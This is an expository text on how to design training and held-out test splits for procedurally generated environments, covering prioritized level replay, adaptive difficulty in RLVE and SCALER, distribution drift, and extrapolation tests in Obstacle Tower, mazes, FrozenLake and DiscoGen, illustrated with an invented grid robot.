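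Jiang and colleagues also tested the method on a difficult maze task from MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds. Agents that used it to choose among 6,000 training levels did better on new levels than agents that sampled uniformly from about 4 billion. The comparison is based on only three training runs, but it suggests that choosing levels well can help more than having several hundred thousand times as many levels.

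Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024), in *DRED*, investigated why the method helps. They trained a simple classifier to guess, from the activity inside an agent's network, which of 200 Procgen levels the agent was playing. Random guessing would be right 0.5% of the time. The classifier was right 49% of the time for agents trained with uniform sampling and 35% for agents trained with prioritized replay. They argue that an agent can predict its return on a particular level almost perfectly only if it recognizes that level, so memorized levels get low scores and the program stops replaying them. The researchers also tried choosing levels by how hard they were to recognize. This cut the classifier's accuracy to 19% and produced the smallest generalization gap, but also the worst test scores.

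When a generator has too many levels to list, the program can keep a limited store of the highest-scoring ones and mix them with new draws. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still describes this method as effective and widely adopted, and uses the same formula to choose from its own store. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) notes that the original method has no robustness guarantee, so its theory does not rule out a policy that does very badly on some levels.

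### Raising the difficulty with the agent's success

If the generator has a working difficulty setting, the training program can raise it as the agent improves. Justesen and colleagues did this with their arcade games in 2018, and Zeng and colleagues do the same for language models in RLVE.

With the algorithm that they use, problems that are much too easy or too hard for the model contribute little to training. The model attempts each problem several times, and training reinforces the attempts that scored higher than the others. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the scores are all equal, and the program discards the problem. With eight independent pass-or-fail attempts and a success rate of p, the chance of a mixed result is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This is 99% for a problem that the model solves half the time, but only 8% for one that it solves 99% or 1% of the time.

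RLVE therefore keeps a range of difficulty settings for each environment, from a lowest setting ℓ to a highest setting h. Both start at 0.

1. The program picks a setting at random between ℓ and h and generates a problem.
2. If the problem is at setting h, the program adds the model's attempts to a count b and the correct ones to a count a.
3. When b reaches a minimum, by default the number of attempts made on eight problems, the program checks whether a/b is at least 90%. If it is, h rises by 1. Both counts then go back to zero, whatever the result.
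4. If the range now contains more than four settings, ℓ rises to h − 3.

Suppose the invented robot trains under this rule and attempts each grid 16 times. The program checks its success after 128 attempts at the top setting, and the robot moves up if at least 116 succeeded. The range grows from setting 0 alone to 0–3, then slides to 1–4, 2–5 and 3–6. RLVE has no upper limit, so the designers must add one at 6. Otherwise a robot that does well at setting 6 will start practising on setting 7, which they meant to hold out.

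Zeng and colleagues compared the adaptive rule with fixed ranges of 0–1, 0–20 and 0–100 while training a model with 7 billion parameters to sort lists or multiply numbers. With the range 0–1, the model soon solved everything and stopped learning. With 0–100, too many problems were too hard, and it learned slowly. The adaptive rule did about as well as the range 0–20 or better, even though the test on new problems of the same type favored that range by using almost exactly the same settings.

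The researchers then trained four models on 256 environments at once. After 400 training steps, the highest setting reached varied from 0 to 12, depending on the model and the environment. For all four models, a fixed range of 0–20 in every environment did worse than the adaptive rule. But at least 8 of those 21 settings were harder than any the adaptive rule had reached, so more than a third of the fixed problems probably helped little. The experiment therefore shows that adapting beats a range that is much too wide, but not that it beats a well-chosen range for each environment. Zeng and colleagues argue reasonably that nobody could tune hundreds of ranges by hand.

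RLVE never lowers the difficulty, even if the model gets worse at something it could do before. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *SCALER*, use a rule that works in both directions:

new d = d + β × (accuracy − target), kept between 0 and the environment's maximum.

Here β sets the size of the adjustment and is unrelated to the β in prioritized replay. The result can be a fraction, so for d = 2.3 the program generates three problems at setting 3 for every seven at setting 2.

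Both rules depend on a difficulty setting that actually makes problems harder. *AutoGym* (2026), a paper on tasks for language-model agents, warns that tasks generated in a single pass often have complicated wording but can still be solved by models of similar ability, so their difficulty is "largely cosmetic". With such tasks, an adaptive rule would raise the difficulty setting quickly while the model learned little.

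### Why endless problems from one environment are not enough

Even when the difficulty is well chosen, a model can learn only a limited amount from one environment. Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 of RLVE's 400 environments and built a 2,500-problem test from them. They trained the same four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the remaining environments, using the same setup each time. Each larger collection included the smaller ones. For all four models, training on more environments improved results on the 50 that were set aside.

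Xu and colleagues plausibly attribute the single environment's weaker result to its problems all following a few templates and leading to the same mistakes, even when longer lists or larger networks make them harder. A shortage of problems does not explain the result, because the environment could already generate as many as the training run could use. A model that can sort lists of 20 numbers gets more practice at careful bookkeeping from lists of 30, but it gets no practice at skills such as abandoning a failed approach to a puzzle and trying another.

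The 50 test environments came from the same developers as the training environments, so the models might have learned something about the collection's style. Zeng and colleagues therefore also used outside benchmarks. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already trained for more than 20,000 GPU hours on about 136,000 problems, until it had nearly stopped improving. Training it on all 400 environments for about 1,100 more GPU hours raised its average on six mathematics, programming and logic benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points, compared with 0.49 points from continuing the original training for 3,600 GPU hours.

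This is a fair comparison for someone deciding what to do with a model that has exhausted its training set. However, it does not separate the benefit of generated problems from the benefit of new ones, since a fresh set of handwritten problems might also have helped. In a second experiment, the researchers started from a model without this kind of training and compared RLVE with DeepMath-103K, a fixed set of about 103,000 mathematics problems. RLVE scored about 2 points higher after the same number of steps. But DeepMath-103K contains only mathematics, so RLVE had an advantage on the two of the six benchmarks that test programming and logic.

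Writing 400 environments by hand takes a lot of work, and Zeng and colleagues found that language models could not yet do it reliably without supervision. Xu and colleagues automated the job by starting from programming-contest problems, which come with known solutions. A language model writes a program that generates new inputs, and the known solutions supply the answers. If several correct solutions disagree on an input, the generator is faulty. Xu and colleagues produced 2,739 environments this way. In tests with 8, 64, 512 and all 2,739 environments, both of the models they trained scored higher as the number of environments increased.

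The comparison with other training material confirms only part of RLVE's advantage. The table gives average scores on five benchmarks for models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters.

| Training material | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7 | 35.9 |
| DeepMath-103K | 39.1 | 51.1 |
| MATH-7.5k, another fixed set | 38.9 | 52.0 |
| RLVE | 37.8 | 53.5 |
| SCALER | 40.2 | 54.3 |

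RLVE beat both fixed sets with the larger model and lost to both with the smaller one. These differences are small, and changing SCALER's settings can alter them. SCALER retires an environment after the model has spent five steps in a row either completely stuck or at the maximum difficulty. When Xu and colleagues raised this limit from five steps to ten, SCALER's average for the smaller model fell from 40.2 to 38.1, below both fixed sets. A lead of a point or two in this table is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

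*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, credits RLVE with establishing a "scaling law" for the number of environments, but four collection sizes from a single suite are weak evidence for a law. The survey also cites a project with more than 45,000 software environments, in which scores on a programming benchmark rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of environments. If that pattern holds, each equal gain requires multiplying the number of environments by the same factor, so each gain takes more new environments than the last. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that developers should make the rules of their environments more complex as well as add more instances.

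### When adaptive selection drifts from the intended levels

Choosing levels for their training value changes the training distribution, so the agent may become good at the levels it practises on but worse at the mixture of levels its designers care about.

Garcin and colleagues found signs of this in Procgen. In 3 of the 16 games, prioritized replay did no better than uniform sampling on new levels and did worse on the training levels. When they increased the number of training levels in *Miner*, a game about digging for diamonds, agents trained with uniform sampling scored higher on new levels. With prioritized replay, the generalization gap also shrank, but only because scores on the training levels fell. These agents still did well when training levels were weighted by how often the replay method chose them, but did worse when every level counted equally.

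Garcin and colleagues call this loss the ShiftGap. In the notation used earlier for average returns, it is

ShiftGap(π) = Σ q(c) · R(π, c) − Σ p(c) · R(π, c),

where q(c) is the probability that the adaptive method gives level c, and p(c) is the intended probability, here the same for every training level. Suppose the invented robot has reached the range 3–6 and crosses 80% of the grids at each of those settings, but has lost some of its skill on open grids and crosses only 60% at settings 0 to 2. Its average under the adaptive method is 80%. With all seven settings counted equally it is about 71%, so the ShiftGap is about 9 percentage points. The designers can measure this without touching the hidden test levels.

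The evidence from *Miner* is less clear than it looks, because Jiang and colleagues had reported that prioritized replay improved the test score there from 8.7 to 9.6 with the same number of training levels. They averaged ten training runs and Garcin and colleagues averaged five, so some of the disagreement may be chance. Neither paper is a sound basis for predicting in which games performance will suffer.

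The risk is greater when a program also invents new levels. Garcin and colleagues built a MiniGrid task in which the agent sees only the squares next to it and must find a hidden goal. Moss tiles are more common near the goal and lava tiles less common, so a good policy follows the moss. The researchers supplied 512 levels with this pattern and compared several training methods. Some methods created extra levels without regard to the pattern, so moss could lead nowhere or away from the goal. Agents trained this way did badly on both new levels with the pattern and the original 512.

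The researchers' own method, DRED, trains a second neural network on the 512 levels to produce similar ones. Agents train mostly on the originals at first, and the generated levels are added gradually. On 2,048 held-out levels, DRED's agents earned about 1.2 times the return of the next best method, and on mazes with nine times the area, they solved three times as many. When the researchers kept the gradual introduction but replaced the second network with random edits to existing levels, the agents did worse than with DRED but better than with any of the other methods. When they also dropped the gradual introduction, performance fell much further. Because Garcin and colleagues designed the task so that drift would hurt performance, the results do not show how often drift happens elsewhere.

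## Choosing what to withhold from training

Withholding some seeds hardly changes the test when an agent trains on a new level in every episode. Unless the generator has few distinct levels, nearly every randomly chosen test level would be new to the agent anyway, so the agent's recent training score already measures how well it does on unfamiliar levels. This is why CoinRun agents trained on an unlimited supply of levels scored almost the same in training and testing.

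To learn more from a test, designers have to withhold more than seeds. They can withhold the look of some objects, certain combinations of features, part of a parameter's range, or a whole environment. These options are listed from closest to the task the agent practised to furthest from it, but agents do not always find the tests harder in that order.

### New seeds

If a generator takes only a seed, designers can choose only how many levels the agent trains on. Kirk and colleagues distinguish training on a single level, on a small set, and on all but a few levels. They think the last kind of test reveals little about generalization beyond whether the agent has avoided memorizing. They still want it to become the standard test throughout reinforcement learning, because researchers previously tended to test agents in the environment they had trained in.

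Testing on new seeds is more informative when the training set is small, because an agent can do well on 200 levels by memorizing them. Researchers still use Procgen this way. In *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained agents for 25 million steps on 200 easy levels of each game and tested them on other levels. They compared a more stable version of deep Q-learning, the method behind DQN, with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. Their method averaged 0.40 on new levels and PPO averaged 0.33, on a scale where 0 is roughly the worst score in a game and 1 is roughly the best.

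An agent can improve its test score by learning the training levels better or by losing less of its skill on new ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that their method helps agents cope with varied levels, but their summary table contains no training scores, so readers can't use it to tell these explanations apart.

A high score on new seeds shows that an agent can handle the generator's usual output. If an agent trained on only a few levels scores badly, it may have memorized them, or the levels may have been too similar to teach the general rule. If an agent trained on an unlimited supply of levels scores badly, memorization is unlikely, and the agent has probably not learned the task well on any levels.

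### Generators with more controls than a seed

To keep red walls out of training, designers need a generator with a separate input for colour. Withholding seeds won't work, because any seed might produce red walls. Kirk and colleagues call a generator controllable if researchers can set such features directly, and a black box if it takes only a seed. Of the 55 environments in their survey, 21 used black-box generation, and some of those also had direct controls.

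To test a single feature with a black-box generator, researchers have to label the finished levels or rewrite the program so that they can set the feature themselves. Kirk and colleagues recommend that researchers control the features they want to study and let the seed determine everything else. This is sensible because someone specifying every wall by hand would never produce enough variety.

The generator for the invented robot needs only a small change to withhold some colours from training. The seed now determines each grid's colours. The designers could instead supply a list of permitted colours, with a shorter list for training than for testing. The walls would stay where they were because the layout has its own random stream.

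The US Army Research Lab's *Procgen OOD Benchmark* (OOD stands for "out of distribution") adds controls of this kind to Procgen. Researchers can withhold some of the player images, enemy images, backgrounds, or platform difficulties, or some of every type that a game supports. CoinRun supports all four types, *BigFish* supports only enemies and backgrounds, and *Chaser* and *Plunder* support none. Researchers also set the fraction to withhold, from 0 to 1, which can differ between training and testing.

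Backgrounds have no natural order, so the program withholds some of them. For ordered values such as platform difficulty, researchers choose between two modes. In "extrapolate" mode, the program withholds the top of the range, so the test values are higher than any in training. In "interpolate" mode, it withholds a stretch in the middle. If the invented robot trained on settings 0 to 2 and 5 to 6, settings 3 and 4 would test interpolation and settings 7 to 9 would test extrapolation.

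These controls can give misleading averages. In the lab's own example, the agent trains on about half of the backgrounds and is tested on all of them, so about half of the test levels look familiar. An agent that scored 9 on the familiar levels and 3 on the rest would average 6, and the average alone wouldn't show that it had nearly failed on new backgrounds.

The problem is worse when researchers withhold a small fraction of everything. Suppose they withhold a tenth of the values in each of CoinRun's four types and test on the full range. If the generator chooses all values equally often, about 66% (0.9⁴) of the test levels contain nothing withheld. Researchers should therefore report a separate score for the levels that contain withheld features. The US Army Research Lab lists its paper on the benchmark as in progress and gives no results for agents.

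### New appearances

Obstacle Tower has produced better evidence on appearance. Its floors come in five visual themes, called Ancient, Moorish, Industrial, Modern and Future, which differ in their surfaces and in the shapes of objects. Juliani and colleagues proposed three testing schemes:

- No generalization: the agent trains on one fixed tower and plays the same tower in the test. Researchers report results for five random seeds of the agent.
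- Weak generalization: the agent trains on 100 towers and plays five others in the test. Researchers repeat each test with five random seeds of the agent.
- Strong generalization: the agent also meets a new visual theme in the test. In the published experiment, the training themes were Ancient and Moorish, and the test theme was Industrial.

The researchers tested the 15 Unity volunteers, along with agents that had trained for 20 million steps on either one tower or 100. The agents used either PPO or Rainbow, a successor to DQN. The table gives the average number of floors cleared out of 25.

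| Test | People | PPO, one tower | PPO, 100 towers | Rainbow, one tower | Rainbow, 100 towers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tower | 15.2 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 4.8 |
| New towers | 15.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| New towers in a new theme | 9.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The Rainbow agent trained on one tower cleared seven of its floors but only one floor of a new tower. Juliani and colleagues think it had probably memorized the way to the key and the locked door. Training on 100 towers raised the score on new towers to 3.4, but the agent lost most of this skill when the theme changed. The PPO agent trained on 100 towers had too little skill to show the effect of changing the theme.

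People also did worse in the new theme, clearing about 40% fewer floors than people tested on new towers in familiar themes. Few people were tested and their scores varied a lot, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But the Industrial theme may be harder in itself, in which case unfamiliarity would not entirely explain the agents' failure.

A follow-up study makes this unlikely. In *Obstacle Tower Without Human Demonstrations*, Pleines, Jitsev and colleagues (2020) trained PPO agents on 100 towers in the Ancient, Industrial and Modern themes and withheld Moorish and Future. These agents did better in the Industrial theme than in the Ancient one. Their training setup differed from that of the 2019 agents, but their results show that an agent can learn to play in the Industrial theme if it has trained there.

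Pleines and colleagues ended each episode after ten floors. Their agents reached floor 8.66 on average on the training towers, about floor 6 on new towers in the training themes, and floors 1.15 and 0.93 in the two withheld themes. The average therefore fell by less than three floors on new towers and by about five more in new themes. An earlier version of the approach had placed seventh in a public Obstacle Tower competition, but the competition's hidden towers used only themes that competitors could train on, so a good result there was no evidence of how an agent would perform in new themes.

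However, three themes provide very little variety. CoinRun agents needed thousands of layouts before they could reliably handle new ones, so it would be surprising if an agent could learn what all themes have in common from only three. The results show that these agents could not handle a new theme after training on three, but leave open whether training on hundreds would have been enough.

If an agent succeeds in a new theme, it can recognize the important objects by something that the theme does not change. If it fails, it may be unable to recognize a door or a key but still able to plan a route. It may also fail because the new theme makes an object hard to see. Even on the training themes, the agents of Pleines and colleagues solved a puzzle that needs two jumps in a row about 30% of the time in Industrial, 33% in Modern, and never in Ancient. The researchers suggest that a key is hard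 to see against Ancient's brown surroundings. A tester can check for such effects by training a reference agent on all the themes and comparing its scores across them.

### New combinations of familiar features

Designers can also build a test in which every feature is familiar and only the combination is new. Kirk and colleagues describe a simulated world with adjustable friction and gravity. In some training levels, friction varies from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1. In the others, gravity varies over that range while friction stays at 1. The agent therefore practises with low friction and with low gravity, but never with both at once. The researchers call a test with both at 0.5 "combinatorial interpolation".

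Suppose the invented robot can also have wheels that sometimes slip. It trains on settings 0 to 6 with normal wheels, but only on settings 0 to 3 with slipping ones. It is then tested on settings 4 to 6 with slipping wheels, using new seeds. The robot has practised with crowded grids and with slipping wheels, but never with both together. If it succeeds, what it learned about slipping in open grids also works in crowded ones.

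If the robot fails on the withheld combination, it may have learned a habit that works only in open grids, such as staying two squares away from every wall in case it slips. The combination may also be harder than either feature alone, because a slip in a narrow passage can force a long detour that may use up the robot's 100 moves. A reference robot trained on all the combinations would help distinguish these cases.

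The choice of training levels also affects how fair the test is. In the friction and gravity example, one of the two always stays at 1, so the agent can't learn that both can change together. The invented robot at least experiences slipping wheels at four different settings. Kirk and colleagues expect this kind of overlap to make generalization easier.

Researchers can't easily test an agent on combinations of features withheld from training if the level generator is a black box. Procgen's levels, for example, combine many features, but a tester who knows only the seeds can't confirm that a particular combination was missing from training.

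### New parameter ranges

Training can leave out values in the middle of a range or at one end. Interpolating to missing middle values is usually easier, because the agent has practised on both sides of the gap. Success is therefore weak evidence of a general skill, but failure is a serious warning. An agent that can extrapolate to values well beyond its training range has probably learned something general. Failure to extrapolate is a weaker warning, because Kirk and colleagues would expect standard methods to fail when nothing in training determines what the agent should do with such values.

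Extrapolation tests can use levels that are easier than those in training, as well as harder ones. Justesen's experiments with Zelda agents showed that practice on the hardest levels may not carry over to easier ones, so designers should consider both ends of the difficulty range when choosing what to withhold.

Evaluators should also extend the range of only one parameter at a time. If a robot fails on a larger grid with more walls and a weaker battery, they won't know which change caused the failure. The width of the training range matters too. A robot trained only at setting 6 has less information to use at setting 7 than one that has seen how grids change from 0 to 6.

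Kirk and colleagues rank extrapolation to new categories as harder than extrapolation along an ordered range. Obstacle Tower's themes are such categories. A robot that has seen 20 and 24 walls has some basis for dealing with 28, but an agent that has seen Ancient and Moorish rooms has little idea what an Industrial door looks like. A change of theme can therefore hurt an agent more than a change in difficulty, even though the task stays the same.

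### Whole new environments

The tests furthest from training use an environment that the agent never trained on. Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 of RLVE's 400 environments for such tests, and the organizers of a competition based on Procgen built four extra games for the evaluation. Success in a new environment suggests that the agent has learned a skill that several tasks share, such as keeping track of intermediate results.

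An agent may fail in a new environment only because it lacks a fact it needs there. Kirk and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts with no knowledge and trains on one level of *NetHack*. It may meet unfamiliar creatures on other levels, and it is unreasonable to expect it to know how to deal with them. A language model starts with a lot of general knowledge, so testing it on new environments makes more sense, but it is harder to know what it has not seen.

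*Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much care this separation takes. It introduces DiscoGen, which generates research tasks for language-model agents that write new machine learning algorithms. In one task, an agent might write a loss function, the formula that measures an image classifier's errors during training. The agent can test its ideas on two collections of images. The researchers then use its formula to train a classifier on a third collection and score the result.

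The program creates the files for the third collection only after the agent has finished, so the agent can't read them. It also overwrites any changes the agent made to code it was not supposed to edit. Keeping the third collection separate exposes code that is fitted too closely to the collections the agent experimented on. Goldie and colleagues found that agents' code often failed for this reason, for example because it assumed that all data would have the same dimensions.

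Researchers who use DiscoGen to improve an agent also need to keep some tasks for testing it. The generator covers 14 areas of machine learning. In each area it can vary which parts of the code the agent may change and which datasets it uses for experiments and for the final score. An area with m changeable parts, d datasets and b versions of the underlying code has

N = 6 · b · (2ᵐ − 1) · (3ᵈ − 2ᵈ⁺¹ + 1)

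tasks. The 6 comes from three ways of scoring and two kinds of starting code. The agent must be able to change at least one part, which leaves 2ᵐ − 1 choices. Each dataset can serve for experiments, for the final score or for neither, which gives 3ᵈ arrangements. The last bracket removes those with no dataset for experiments or none for the final score.

Of the roughly 99 billion tasks, 98% belong to one area, in which several agents learn together. Goldie and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the area first and then a task within it. Otherwise, an agent trained on billions of tasks would practise almost entirely in that one area.

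DiscoBench is a small fixed set of tasks chosen for testing. The generator can also produce these tasks, so training can include them by chance. The smallest area, greenhouse gas prediction, has only 900 tasks, three of which belong to DiscoBench. A training run that drew 300 of them at random would include one DiscoBench task on average. Researchers can prevent this by setting the generator to skip those three configurations, but the datasets that DiscoBench reserves for its final scores can still appear in other training tasks.

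Goldie and colleagues tested a stricter separation by withholding whole areas. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite a research agent's instructions based on the agent's results on 1, 5, 10 or 30 generated tasks. They then rated the resulting agents using Elo, which is calculated from pairwise comparisons.

| Tasks used to write the instructions | Familiar areas, experiment datasets | Familiar areas, final datasets | Withheld areas, final datasets |
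|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 955 | 965 | 983 |
| 5 | 1063 | 978 | 994 |
| 10 | 935 | 991 | 1000 |
| 30 | 1047 | 1067 | 1024 |

On the final datasets in familiar areas, going from 1 task to 30 raised the rating by 102 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 64% of comparisons. In the withheld areas, the gain was 41 points, or about 56% of comparisons. The confidence intervals for 1 and 30 tasks overlap there, so the evidence that the better instructions also help in new areas is suggestive at best.

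The ratings also show why it matters which datasets the researchers withhold. The instructions based on five tasks rated slightly higher than those based on 30 on the datasets that agents could experiment with, but 89 points lower on the final datasets.

Researchers can withhold a task only from the training they control. The language model inside the agent may have been trained on text about the datasets long before the experiment. Goldie and colleagues acknowledge this risk and plan a private version of DiscoBench with datasets they have not mentioned publicly.

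### Fixing the split before training

For the invented robot, the designers could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the claim they want to test. "The robot can cross grids in unfamiliar colours" requires a different split from "the robot can cross grids with more walls".
2. List everything that the generator varies, and decide which values the robot may train on. The list should also include features that never vary, such as the charger's position along the right-hand wall, because a test with the same generator can't show whether the robot depends on them.
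3. Reserve a block of seeds for testing at every setting. Build one test set that differs from training only in its seeds, and then others that each add one further change.
4. Divide the withheld material into a development set and a final test set. If the designers compare several versions of the robot on the final set and keep the best, they are using the test as part of training. For colours, the two sets need different withheld colours as well as different seeds.
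5. Run the solver on the test grids, and check their difficulty with a reference robot trained on the full range of settings, colours and wheels.
6. Build the limits into the training program. It should reject withheld colours and combinations, stop raising the difficulty at setting 6, and skip any grid whose layout matches a test grid. The designers should generate a large sample of training grids and check it before starting a long run.
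7. Record the generator's version, the split and the score that would count as success on each test set.

The plan could produce these test sets:

| Test set | Settings | Colours | Wheels | Compare with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New seeds | 0–6 | familiar | normal | recent training score with normal wheels |
| New colours | 0–6 | withheld | normal | new seeds |
| New combination | 4–6 | familiar | slipping | new seeds at 4–6, and slipping wheels at 0–3 |
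| Harder grids | 7–9 | familiar | normal | new seeds |

The designers should finish this record before they see any results. Otherwise, if the robot copes with harder grids but fails in new colours, they could drop the colour test and claim they had planned to test only harder grids.

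## Holding out harder levels

A robot that does well on new seeds at settings 0 to 6 may have learned a procedure that works on any grid, such as following open squares towards the charger and backing out of dead ends. It may instead have learned many separate responses to the wall patterns that are common at those settings. Either policy would pass a test on new seeds at those settings, because the same patterns recur. At settings 7 to 9 the walls are closer together and the patterns change, so only the procedure should still work.

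Scores within the trained range are a poor guide to which policy an agent has learned. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) compares versions of an arithmetic-learning network that differ in how far back the training signal travelled through the network's repeated steps. Several versions solved between 97% and 99.6% of problems in the trained range but under 14% beyond it. The version that did best beyond the range solved 71% of problems there and 96% within it, so a researcher choosing by in-range score would have rejected it.

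### A network that solves much larger mazes

Some networks can solve much harder problems than the ones they trained on. Recurrent networks apply the same computation repeatedly, so a tester can let them run longer on a harder problem. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021) describes recurrent networks that trained on small mazes with 20 repetitions. They solved about half of a set of larger mazes, and over 70% when given five more repetitions. An agent may therefore fail a harder level only because it had too little time to compute.

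*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) tested a later network of this type, trained only on 9×9 mazes. With 3,000 repetitions, the network solved all 100 test mazes at each size tried, up to 99×99.

The training mazes also never contained loops, and their starting points always had only one exit. When the researchers allowed starts with several exits, accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%. Adding loops also cut accuracy sharply, and extra repetitions didn't help.

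The network's failures on loops suggest that it had learned a method similar to filling in dead ends until only the route remains. This simple method doesn't work on loops because a loop has no dead end. The network's output matched the method's on 98.8% of about 143,000 mazes. But the network often failed when the start had several exits, although filling in dead ends works perfectly well on those mazes. It had learned something close to a general procedure, with an exception that varying only the size of the mazes would not have revealed.

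### More of the same steps, or a new skill

A harder level can require a new skill as well as more of the same steps, as with the locked doors in Obstacle Tower. An agent whose procedure works perfectly over more steps can still fail at the new skill, so testers need to know whether their difficulty setting adds steps, new skills, or both.

*In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case much like that of the invented robot. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,000 maps of *FrozenLake*, a game in which the player crosses a grid to a treasure without stepping into a hole. The training maps ranged from 3×3 to 6×6, and the test maps went up to 10×10. The researchers trained several versions of the model, which differed in the reasoning they wrote out before answering.

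One version, which described each step in words, solved 91% of new maps at the trained sizes and 59% of larger maps. On many of the larger maps, though, the start and the treasure happened to be so close together that the route would have fitted on a 6×6 map. When the researchers placed the start and treasure at least six squares apart, the score fell to 9%.

To separate distance from map size, they then placed the training maps at random positions inside 10×10 maps, so every map had the same size. Distance is the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps between start and treasure. The training maps had distances up to 5. The table gives the percentage of maps solved.

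| Written working | 4 (trained) | 5 (trained) | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 43 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Description of each step | 65 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Description, plus coordinates after each move | 89 | 74 | 75 | 56 | 44 | 44 |
| Steps of A*, a standard route-finding algorithm | 96 | 89 | 85 | 63 | 56 | 46 |

The first two versions' performance drops to almost nothing at the first distance they had not practised, so their skill probably depended on the distances in the training maps. The versions that wrote out coordinates lose little or no performance at that distance, then get gradually worse. They seem to have a procedure that works beyond the training distances but becomes less reliable as routes get longer. Neuhaus and colleagues suggest that writing down the current position helps the model keep track of its progress.

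Even the A* version did badly when the route was more complicated. On maps of the trained sizes it normally solved 98%, but only 46% when the shortest route needed at least five turns. On larger maps it solved 11% with five turns and 1% with eight. The number of directions mattered too. A route that uses three of the four directions must include two opposite ones, so the player has to double back. The training maps rarely required this. Practice on 1,000 extra maps that needed all four directions raised the model's score on larger maps of that kind from 17% to 55%, so lack of practice accounts for much of the failure.

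The order of difficulty can be different for other models, so testers can't tell from the puzzle alone which change will hurt a model most. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) reports maze tests of general-purpose language models. The strongest, DeepSeek-V3, solved 96% of 3×3 mazes but only 6% of 10×10 mazes. Branching and dead ends hardly mattered. At 5×5, success was between 30% and 32% for all three grades of maze. Most individual moves were legal even when the whole route was wrong.

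### Four arcade games at two difficulties

Justesen and colleagues ran one of the earliest experiments comparing training difficulty with test difficulty. In Zelda, Solarfox, Frogs and Boulderdash, they trained some agents only on generated levels at the top difficulty, 1. Others trained progressively, starting at difficulty 0 and moving up by 0.01 after each win and down by 0.01 after each loss. Under such a rule, difficulty tends to settle where the agent wins about half its games. In Zelda, they also trained some agents at a fixed difficulty of 0.5 and others on one or four handmade levels.

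Every agent then played 30 generated levels at difficulty 0.5, 30 at difficulty 1, and five handmade levels. The researchers normally trained four agents per method and tested each one 30 times on every test set. The Zelda results show why raw scores are hard to compare across difficulties.

| Training | Steps | Score at 0.5 | Share of maximum | Score at 1 | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
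| Highest possible | – | 4.40 | 100% | 6.87 | 100% |
| Random play | – | 0.38 | 9% | 0.22 | 3% |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 60 million | 3.45 | 78% | 4.00 | 58% |
| Fixed at 1 | 60 million | 0.27 | 6% | 3.56 | 52% |
| Progressive | 60 million | 3.44 | 78% | 4.28 | 62% |
| Fixed at 1 | 100 million | 3.05 | 69% | 4.38 | 64% |
| Progressive | 100 million | 3.82 | 87% | 4.51 | 66% |

The agents trained at difficulty 0.5 earned 78% of the maximum score at that difficulty and 58% at difficulty 1. Their raw score rose from 3.45 to 4.00, but the maximum rose more, probably because the harder levels contain more enemies and the player earns points for killing them.

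That drop doesn't show a failure to extrapolate either. Agents trained at difficulty 1 for the same number of steps earned only 52% of the maximum there, and the agents trained at 0.5 did slightly better without ever practising at that difficulty. Most of their drop must therefore come from the levels being harder. Without this comparison, a reader would probably have blamed unfamiliarity.

The agents trained at difficulty 1 scored 0.27 at difficulty 0.5 after 60 million steps but 3.05 after 100 million. The low early score is strange because at 60 million steps the same agents averaged between 1.37 and 2.88 on four of the five handmade levels. The paper doesn't explain it, and an error in the test or the table is possible.

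In Frogs, agents trained at difficulty 1 won almost no levels on either generated test set. Progressive agents won 81% of levels at difficulty 0.5 and 57% at difficulty 1. The easy levels were smaller, so an agent could reach the goal by luck and start learning.

Progressive training worked less well in Boulderdash, where agents stopped winning once difficulty reached about 0.2. Both generated test sets, at difficulties 0.5 and 1, were therefore much harder than the levels they had practised on. The agents scored 37% of the maximum at 0.5, compared with 20% for random play, and 16% at 1, compared with 12%. The researchers suspect that enemies and falling boulders killed the agents as soon as the generator introduced them, which would mean the agents lacked a skill rather than training steps. In Solarfox, progressive agents jiggled around their starting point to collect nearby gems, which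 works on easy levels because the gems are close. At difficulty 1 they scored 41% of the maximum, compared with 63% for the agent trained at that difficulty.

The handmade levels mostly tested how agents cope with levels unlike the generator's, rather than with harder ones. In Zelda, agents trained on four handmade levels scored 1.91 on the fifth, while no agent trained on generated levels scored more than 0.96. This is only one level, but it suggests that training on a few similar levels can work better than training on unlimited different ones. In Boulderdash, agents trained at difficulty 1 earned between 10% and 20% of the maximum on the handmade levels. When the researchers compared those levels statistically with 1,000 generated ones, all five lay far outside the generator's usual output. One handmade Frogs level starts the player in a row with a river, which the generator never does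 at any difficulty.

### Language models that train on easy problems

For language models, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, built the separation between more steps and new skills into the test itself. Their 40 generators produce mathematics problems at numbered levels of complexity, and they distinguish three ways in which a test problem can go beyond training:

- Exploratory: the same method on a larger case, such as counting rectangles in a twelve-sided figure after practice on an eight-sided one.
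- Compositional: a combination of two skills that the model practised separately.
- Transformative: a problem that looks familiar but needs a different method, because the practised one fails or takes far too long.

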